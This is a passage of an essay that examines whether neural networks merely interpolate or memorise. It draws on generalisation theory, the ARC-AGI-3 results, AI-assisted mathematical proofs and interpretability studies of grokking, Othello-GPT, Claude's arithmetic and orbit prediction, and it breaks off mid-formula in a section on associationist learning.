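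These views are compatible. For example, if 1,000 training points are spaced evenly around a circle, a new point on the circle between two of them lies outside the polygon whose corners are the training points. Predicting its value is therefore extrapolation by Balestriero's definition. But the new point has a training example close by on either side along the circle, so Chollet would call the same prediction interpolation.

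Chollet's definition makes the first premise more plausible but harder to test. For most tasks nobody knows the shape of the surface, and the features a network learns affect which inputs are close together for it. If we call a new case "near" whenever a network handles it well, the premise is true by definition and predicts nothing, so a critic has to say in advance which cases are far. Freeborn suggests that arguments about interpolation often stand in for a deeper disagreement about understanding, and that unclear terms have confused these arguments.

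### Why memorisation is not the explanation

A simpler version of the objection is that networks succeed by storing their examples. Statistical theory once gave good reason to expect this. As Freeborn recounts, statisticians predicted that once a model had enough parameters to store every training example, it would memorise them instead of generalising, and its predictions on new data would get worse.

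A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues counts against the view that networks only memorize their training data. They trained one network, with about 1.6 million parameters, on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. It classified about 86% of new photographs correctly after training on the real labels, but only about 10%, which is chance, after training on random ones. Memorizing labels would do no better than chance on new photographs, so the rest must come from regularities the network learned. Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler later found that 3.3% of the test photographs had near-duplicates in the training set, far too few to account for the difference.

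Researchers then found that making networks larger could improve their predictions well past the size where, in theory, they should have got worse. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new cases often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern "double descent" in 2019. The error peaks at about the size where a model can only just fit every training example. At that size there may be only one function that fits, and it has to bend sharply to pass through every noisy point. A larger model can fit the same points in many ways, some of them much smoother.

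A model with two weights, a and b, helps explain why training would end at a smooth curve. Suppose its only training example requires a + 2b = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Gradient descent starting from a = 0 and b = 0 always changes b twice as much as a, so it ends at a = 1 and b = 2. This solution has the smallest sum of squares, 5, whereas a = 5 and b = 0 has 25. The loss does not include a penalty for large weights, so the small weights result from the training procedure and the starting point. The same tendency often helps large networks to generalise, but in Marcus's network it leaves the weight for the last digit close to 0, which produces the answer 1110.

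Other researchers attribute generalisation to a bias towards simple functions, which networks have before training begins. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. When they set the weights at random, simple functions appeared repeatedly. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions were equally likely, a sample of billions would almost certainly contain no repeats. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Louis and other colleagues argue that this bias is strong enough to offset the enormous number of complicated functions that also fit the data. When they chose starting weights that weakened the bias, networks generalised less well on simple problems.

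In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson adds that simpler models such as polynomials can show the same effects if they have many parameters and a mild bias towards simple solutions. His argument partly supports both sides of the dispute, since neural networks do behave like other kinds of regression, but regression generalises better than the objection assumes.

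A particular success may still be due to memory, since the test question, or one very like it, may have been in the training data.

### Altered problems

One way to test whether a fitted curve reaches beyond its data is to change a familiar problem slightly. In 2024 a team at Apple, led by Iman Mirzadeh, altered the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and sometimes added an irrelevant remark. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered the tested models' scores by as much as 65%.

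Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attracted more attention. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave puzzles of increasing size to models that write out their reasoning. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter reasoning even though the puzzles were harder. Telling them the solution method made little difference. One model solved towers that took 31 moves but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that took 11, and the researchers suspected that it had seen fewer examples of river crossings in training.

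Alex Lawsen replied in a half-joking comment, written with the language model Claude Opus, that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. He also pointed out that a tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write down, and that models could instead write a short program to solve it. That limit doesn't explain the failures at eight or ten discs, which take far fewer moves. A later study by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that, once the impossible cases were removed, models could solve river crossings with over a hundred pairs of travellers but still struggled with towers of about eight discs.

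A small, constant error rate can produce this kind of collapse. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 99% and never corrects a mistake:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The method and the skill at each move are the same at every puzzle size. This can't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, but it shows that a model's success rate can fall to zero before the model reaches the limit of what it has learned. The fall does show the limit of what the model can do reliably without checking its work.

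The "robustness strategy" is a general way of arguing from a model's failures that it lacks a capacity. A model that has a capacity should succeed on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails on one of them, the capacity becomes a less likely explanation of its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues, who use this name for the argument, accept it as a legitimate reason to be less confident that the model has the capacity, provided that nothing else explains the failure equally well.

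When a model gets something wrong, the cause is often something other than a lack of ability. Language models used to be notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". They receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters, so Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a fault of perception. Linguists also distinguish competence, the knowledge and abilities a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. A model that can solve a problem but runs out of room to write the answer has the competence but fails in performance.

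People also fail on altered questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's. We usually take this to mean that people sometimes answer from a familiar pattern without checking that it fits, not that they can't understand questions. Some early language models made the same mistake. Models may also answer from familiar patterns, and the kiwi problem is good evidence that some of them did.

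Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, casts doubt on successes just as these points cast doubt on failures. The most informative comparison is therefore between a model's performance on a familiar problem and on an altered version that is no harder. If the model passes the first and regularly fails the second, it probably relied on memory or a superficial pattern to pass the first.

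### Games without instructions

Another approach is to invent tasks that nobody has prepared for. In March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzles, launched a third series, ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to find out what the shapes are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the player's number of actions with that of first-time human players, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

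Language models started very badly and improved within months. These are scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | About 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% |

In between, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, so scores did not climb steadily from the start. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model also finished five public games no model had beaten before.

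The last two rows of the table describe the same model, Astra, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a task to a model and returns its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it keeps, while the other also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already noticed the effect of the harness in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, without retraining, solved all six levels of a game on which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the result shows how a test can underestimate a model's ability.

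The harness made an even larger difference for Zeng and colleagues. They had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the ordinary way and 95.35% with this harness. ARC Prize had not verified the higher figure. The researchers also reran low-scoring games at a stronger setting and kept the better result, and they supplied the scientific method that the model followed. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every user can switch on.

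Astra needed less help of this kind. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. This is hard to reconcile with the first premise if "near" means similar to a stored game, because the model had to find each game's rules by playing.

A critic can answer that the games were not entirely new by September. Developers had had months to study the public ones and could have trained models on similar games of their own. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, reports what similar preparation achieved with a small network of 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC puzzles. By the company's own measurement, the network solved about 76% of a public set from the first series but only about 17% from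 the second. The second series is harder for everyone, so the drop isn't purely a failure to generalise. But the result supports Chollet's warning that training aimed at one family of problems can produce a high score without much general ability. Such training doesn't explain Astra's success so easily, because training that taught a model to discover the rules of unfamiliar games would have taught it something quite general.

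### Unsolved mathematics

Contamination matters much less with open mathematical problems. A model's training data may include everything relevant, but it can't include a proof that nobody has found. In 2026, AI systems produced several new results on such problems.

De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May, AI disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Erdős conjectured that, for a set of points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. A single arrangement can't refute a claim about growth, so a counterexample needs an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that they contain too many pairs. De Toffoli and Duede are critical of AI mathematics but treat this conjecture as settled.

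In September OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving it. The announcement led to what De Toffoli and Duede call a heated dispute about how much of the work people did, so the proof is weak evidence of what a model can do alone.

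OpenAI followed this on 6 October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. To judge the model's ability, we would also need to know how many problems it tried, because 722 manuscripts could reflect a success rate of 90% or of 1%.

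On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of a function closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers has a real part of 1/2, apart from a known series of simple ones. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

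The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library took a day to check the files, and certified both the statement and the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the files. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one that resembled it, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The files also prove a more general version of the hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, though unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that broader versions remain open.

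The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so no result announced in 2026 could win the prize before late 2028. The rules govern recognition, so the delay isn't evidence against the proof. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president calls them rules from "a pre-AI era", and the mathematician James Maynard points out that no human yet fully understands the argument.

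Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof, steering the project towards a promising approach and working on it with Claude for months. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a specific idea about the length of a chain of constructions in the argument, and that he had only a limited command of some of the mathematics. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he gave this account in the week the company went public. The Lean checks confirm the proof but not who contributed what, and the length of the finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it.

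On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof that he had worked on without AI for nearly 12 years. According to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), his former adviser Brian Conrad found the draft credible and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand.

### How much of the reach comes from fitting

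The Riemann proof shows that a system built around a fitted network can contribute more than what people have already written, but it doesn't show that the network could have done it alone. An unreliable model can achieve more with a reliable checker. In the Tower of Hanoi, one uncorrected mistake ruins the solution, whereas a checker can reject wrong attempts, so they waste only time and computation. If each attempt at a lemma, a small intermediate theorem, has one chance in a thousand of being right, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give more than 99%.

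Checking alone can't find a proof, though. If a proof had only 100 steps, with ten options at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful, and most valid steps don't help prove the theorem. In these projects, the model, the mathematician or both had to propose the few steps worth trying. So the fitted function must have captured something about which ideas work in mathematics that extends to problems whose solutions were not in its training data.

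Marcus has argued since 2025 that language models that run code support his case, because they combine a neural network with the kind of symbolic tools he has long recommended. He is right that the network is no longer working alone. But the critic's conclusion was about what systems built by fitting can do, and people also rely on paper, computers and colleagues to check their work. With reinforcement learning, a model can also learn from which of its own proofs pass a proof checker, so its training data isn't limited to what people have written.

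Finding proofs is also only part of mathematics. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) writes that models help him try out arguments and find counterexamples, but that he has seen little evidence that they can develop a theory over time or decide which results matter. He also warns that a model can surround one false step with pages of sensible mathematics. His experience predates the Riemann proof and is limited to the models he happened to use. De Toffoli and Duede object to the Riemann proof itself, because they think a proof should give people insight that they can share. This requirement concerns human understanding, and a proof written by a person could also fail to meet it.

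## What trained networks turn out to compute

The Riemann proof and the scores on unfamiliar games are evidence of what systems built by fitting can do, but not of how the networks inside them do it. Fitting might give a network a collection of associations, each useful for a few kinds of familiar case, or a general procedure that also works on new cases. Either could produce the same training loss, so researchers have to look inside the trained network to find out which it learned.

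Suppose a network is given the moves of a board game, and a researcher suspects that it tracks whether a certain square is occupied. She records the network's activity, meaning the numbers its units produce, at many points in many games. She then fits a small separate model, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the square is occupied. If the probe predicts correctly on new games, the activity contains the information. But the network may not use it, or the probe may be working out the answer itself, since the list of moves contains the same information in a less convenient form. So the researcher intervenes by changing the activity, but not the moves, until the probe predicts that the square is empty. She then checks whether the network's next output is consistent with an empty square.

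### Addition on a clock face

To add two numbers modulo 7, we divide their sum by 7 and keep the remainder, so 5 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, a prime number. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. They used about 3,830 of these for training and kept the rest for testing.

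The network soon answered every training sum correctly but still did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as we would expect if it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network had learned. The method is easiest to follow with modulus 7. The network turns each number into an angle, so that 5 becomes five sevenths of a full turn and 4 becomes four sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, which leaves the clock hand in the same place as two sevenths. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of

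cos(2π(9 − c)/7)

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The cosine reaches 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that 9 − c is a multiple of 7. So c = 2 gets the highest score.

The network never has to compute 9 itself. It starts with the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

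cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The rule gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine for 2. A similar rule gives the sine, and a weighted sum of the two produces the score for each c.

On a single clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers are so close together that the runner-up would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five clocks that run at different speeds. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

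Several tests support this account. A sum of such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies (the speeds of the clocks) from those scores made the network much worse. Deleting everything except the five reduced its loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting its performance.

The network learned the clock method gradually, even though its test accuracy jumped suddenly. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it got no better at unseen sums, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums, because the clock method was already taking over. The memorised answers faded over the next few thousand passes, and the network succeeded on unseen sums only after that.

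Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The clock method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. The networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar. With enough training sums, they generalised without the delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two families of circuits (groups of units that do a job together) matter much for this task, one that memorises and one that generalises.

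This result refutes the claim that regression can only store examples, because the network first memorized its training examples and then, with further training on the same data, learned a rule. But the case is very favourable, since the task has a short, exact rule and every number from 0 to 112 appeared somewhere in the training data. The network learned nothing about numbers outside that range or about ordinary addition.

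Training doesn't always lead to the clock method either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a study in which Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learn a different method, named "pizza", and that one network can run several methods in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), even the number of frequencies depends on the network's design. Still, the trigonometric method appears in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports both the method and the delay in an image generator that did addition using images.

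### The board behind the moves

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in millions of computer-generated games. They gave it only lists of moves, never the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 moves. When they excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the rate on games with all four openings was still only about two in 10,000, so the model wasn't simply recalling games.

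Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the network's activity. Freeborn reports that their best probes identified the contents of a square with an error rate of about 2%, while the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network. The researchers also changed the activity so that the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predictions shifted to the moves legal on that board. The predictions differed from the new board's legal moves by about 0.1 moves on average, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, whose moves the model can't have memorised.

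The first probes needed their own hidden layer, so it was unclear how much of the computation happened in the probes rather than in the model. Nanda later found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. This makes sense because the model predicts both players' moves in turn, and with these labels it can apply the same rule to either side.

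Networks trained on Othello did less well in a later test of what they carry over to new tasks, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The test assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position and gave the network a few labelled games to learn from. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should usually treat different boards differently. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. For four other designs, training on Othello raised the first score but lowered the second.

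Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it drew allowed the same legal moves as the true one, so it had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. If a probe gets each square right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on only about 27% of boards. The two teams also tested different things. Li and colleagues showed that the model uses a representation of the board to do the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues showed that such a representation need not guide what a network learns next.

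Researchers also disagree about how the model computes the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each apply to a particular arrangement of moves. Together, these rules would still produce a usable board.

### Sums and rhymes in language models

Networks trained on one small task may not show how a language model works, since a language model learns thousands of tasks at once. In 2025 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several openly available language models, including versions of Llama 3, do arithmetic. They traced the ability to a small share of the models' units, most of which responded to a simple pattern. For example, one unit might raise the score of every answer between 150 and 180, and another might raise the score of every answer ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get both increases, and further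 units narrow the choice. The researchers concluded that the models combined many partial heuristics, rather than memorising the sums or learning the method taught in schools.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described similar models differently in the same year. They found that the models represented numbers partly as angles and added them using a version of the clock method. The two descriptions may overlap, because a unit that responds to every answer ending in 8 is responding to one angle on a ten-hour clock.

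In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a more detailed study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model, using units that were easier to interpret. They then traced how those units affected one another and checked the results by changing activity in the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, it must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

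Neither path is enough alone, but together they give an exact answer. A "bag of heuristics" can therefore be reliable if its pieces cover every case. The part that handled the 6 and the 9 also became active in quite different texts, such as a citation where the model had to work out the year from a journal's volume number, as we'd expect of a reusable procedure but not of a stored answer to "36 + 59". When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, however, it described the textbook method of carrying the one, because it had learned to calculate and to explain calculation separately.

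In the same study, the model was given a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, its activity represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". So the model was planning ahead, even though pretraining scores its predictions one token at a time. A model that has an ending in mind can better predict the words that lead up to it.

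Anthropic's researchers had a stake in the model and chose which examples to present. They said their methods gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only part of the computation. The changes to the rhyme words are good evidence of planning in those cases, but they don't show how often the model plans.

### Orbits without gravity

The critics' strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict planetary orbits also learns the law of force behind them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the law of force that explains the ellipses and also applies to tides and cannonballs.

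Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, explaining over 99.99% of the variation in position, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly.

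They repeated the test with the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not at all on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time from the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

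A program that searches for a formula in bad predictions will usually find an odd one, so the strange formulas are not laws that the network contains. The comparison with Newton's force is also not quite fair. That force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit, so even a perfect physicist who saw only the orbits could not work out the force on an unfamiliar planet. That could explain errors in the size of the force, but not in its direction. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) reports later experiments on planets, including controls in which the models receive the same velocities and masses.

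Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that excellent prediction is weak evidence that a network has learned a general law. This limits the argument, based on the example of the physics professor's answer, that a program must grasp a subject to predict text about it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that much of the cause lay in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as "banana" and "door". The network had to learn which intervals were close together, and it did so imperfectly. A linear reading of its tokens recovered only 86% of the variation in position, and it is hard to apply a law about distance without accurate distances.

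Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and trained them with squared error. They also added a little noise to the inputs in training, so that the networks learned to recover from small errors in their own predictions. These networks predicted orbits better than the best ones that used tokens. What they represented depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

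| Positions the network sees | Variation in the force that a linear probe recovers | Variation in the shape of the ellipse that a linear probe recovers | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% | Better |
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% | Worse |

With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it. With two, it can't see enough of the orbit for that, but it can use Newton's approach. Over a short time step,

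next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue in a straight line at constant speed, and the last is the effect of gravity.

Liu and colleagues describe this as the difference between a curve-fitter and a physicist. But they fitted both networks by regression, so the difference came from the data, the form of the inputs and the design of the network, not from regression. The "physicist" network also forecast less accurately, because small errors affect a calculation from two points more than they affect a fit to a hundred.

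Liu and colleagues' evidence for Newton's law is weaker than the 99.9% figure makes it look. Acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of the next, current and previous positions. A linear probe could therefore recover it from any network that holds the current and previous positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, whether or not the network computes a force. The researchers also relied on probes and did not repeat the test of adapting the network to a new task. They suggest that a network that uses Newton's law would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation.

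*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) links training on several tasks to internal representations that are more regular and more similar across networks. This may be because a network trained on a single task can use any shortcut that works for it, whereas training on several tasks favors representations that work for all of them.

### Short descriptions and real patterns

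Freeborn offers an account of understanding that fits both the successes and the failures. He holds that a system understands a property of a thing if it has an internal model that tracks the property without merely memorising it, fixed conventions link the model to the thing, and the system can derive predictions from the model. In modular addition, one such convention is that a certain token stands for the number 5. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't require consciousness. Freeborn leaves aside knowledge of causes, which he treats as a further kind of understanding.

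To separate understanding from memorising, he uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Data contain a real pattern if there is a way to describe them that is shorter than listing them and that supports reliable predictions. The test for a shorter description is

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L is length in bits, D is the data and H is a hypothesis. The left-hand side is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of anything else needed to recover the data from it, such as a list of exceptions. The right-hand side is the length of the data written out in full.

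In modular addition, each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits to store. Listing the answers to the 3,830 training sums takes about 26,000 bits, and a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000. The rule "add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" takes a few hundred bits at most and gives every answer correctly.

The test is harder to apply to a network than to a sentence. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has over 200,000 weights. At 16 bits each, they take up more than three million bits, far more than the table of answers. The network counts as a compression only if we describe the function it computes, using its five frequencies and trigonometric rule. Somebody has to find that short description, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

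Compression alone isn't enough, because a network can compress its data by relying on a misleading clue, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. Freeborn therefore adds a test of behaviour, in which researchers change details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a photograph's background, and check that the network's answer stays the same.

His main claim, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, is that networks often have some real understanding, but that it usually consists of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few principles that apply everywhere. The pieces may also use variables that don't match the natural ones, as when Othello-GPT represents "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. He gives three reasons why training tends to produce such patchworks. Large networks can represent a great many of them; gradient descent improves a network step by step and is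 likely to reach one first; and once the loss is low, there is little pressure to reorganise, although weight decay supplied that pressure in modular addition.

One of Freeborn's own experiments shows how much the set-up can contribute to what a system learns. He trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data Kepler had used. One fitted the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of time. It reproduced the observations and some real regularities, but contained nothing that corresponded to an orbit. The other had to explain the observations by an ellipse around the Sun, and it estimated the ellipse's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that whoever supplied the ellipse deserves part of the credit for this result.

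Larger networks for physics also generalize unevenly. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five designs and found that they failed in different ways. DPOT was the most sensitive to conditions unlike its training data, where its error was several times as large. MPP often did worse with pretraining than without it.

### Fractured representations

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed the related "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis in 2025. They compared networks that draw the same picture. In one comparison, the picture was a skull, and the first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among random variations. Changing a single weight in this network could open and close the skull's mouth. The researchers trained the second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Its output was practically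 identical, but changing its weights mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a network can produce perfect output while being poorly organised internally, and that this may make it harder for the network to learn new things or be creative. Vafa's orbit network fits this description, since the trouble appeared only when it had to learn something else. But a single picture is a limited test. The mouth never moved in the training data, so nothing in training favoured representing it separately. Training on thousands of skulls with open and closed mouths would favour doing so.

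The two hypotheses also disagree about the cause of the problem. Kumar and colleagues suspect the training method itself, which optimises a network directly for a fixed objective, whereas the Picbreeder skull emerged from an open-ended search. Freeborn thinks ordinary training can produce unified understanding if the task has a simple rule, the network can represent it, and something in the training favours simplicity. Grokking supports Freeborn on this point, because gradient descent did eventually produce a compact method.

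### What would count against each view

If a network is only a patchwork, different cases depend on different parts of it. The modular addition network instead has one mechanism that handles the whole range of cases. Removing that mechanism ruins performance everywhere, and keeping only that mechanism does no harm, so not all networks are only patchworks. A patchwork could still account for most of what a language model does, and Nikankin's results support that view for arithmetic in the models he studied.

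Someone who claims that a network has learned a general procedure can be proved wrong in a different way. If the network has learned how a system works, a little further training should let it answer new questions about that system, and altering irrelevant details should not change its answers. The orbit network failed the first test. A defender can reply that it never had the necessary information about mass, or that the tokens obscured the distances. Both replies can be tested by supplying the information and repeating the experiment.

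Freeborn's hypothesis is harder to refute because it allows for both success and failure. To be informative, it has to predict which will occur. The "real" part would be in doubt if networks' successes regularly disappeared when researchers changed details that shouldn't matter. The "fractured" part would be in doubt if large networks, trained in the usual way on varied data, regularly organised what they learned around a few variables that many tasks shared. Claude used some of the same parts for sums and for dating journals, which is a small piece of evidence for such shared organisation, though it comes from a model much weaker than those of late 2026.

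## Whether human minds learn in the same way

The fourth objection is that neural networks don't learn as people do, and it could apply even to a network that learned a fully general procedure. Defenders such as Scott Alexander answer that people are fitted to data too. This answer is older than computers, and psychologists tested a version of it on animals long before anyone trained a large network.

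### Habit and prediction error

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, asks where we get the idea that one event makes another happen. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first arrive and the second move, but we see nothing that ties the two events together. We see nothing more in the hundredth such collision than in the first. Hume concludes that repetition changes only the observer, who learns by habit to expect the second event when the first appears. In his view, our idea of a necessary connection comes from feeling this expectation.

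Hume defines a cause as an object that another regularly follows. He then adds, as if it meant the same, that without the first object the second would never have existed. These definitions differ, because storms regularly follow a falling barometer but would still come without one. The first definition needs only seeing, the bottom level of Pearl's ladder, while the second belongs to the top level, imagining.

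This tradition is called associationism. According to its simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, two ideas that we experience together become linked, and one then tends to bring the other to mind. Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the 1960s showed that this is too simple. Once a rat had learned that a light predicts a shock, it didn't learn the same about a sound that was then played with the light, even though the sound and the shock occurred together every time.

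Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule for how an association changes on each trial:

ΔVᵢ = αβ(λ − ΣVⱼ)

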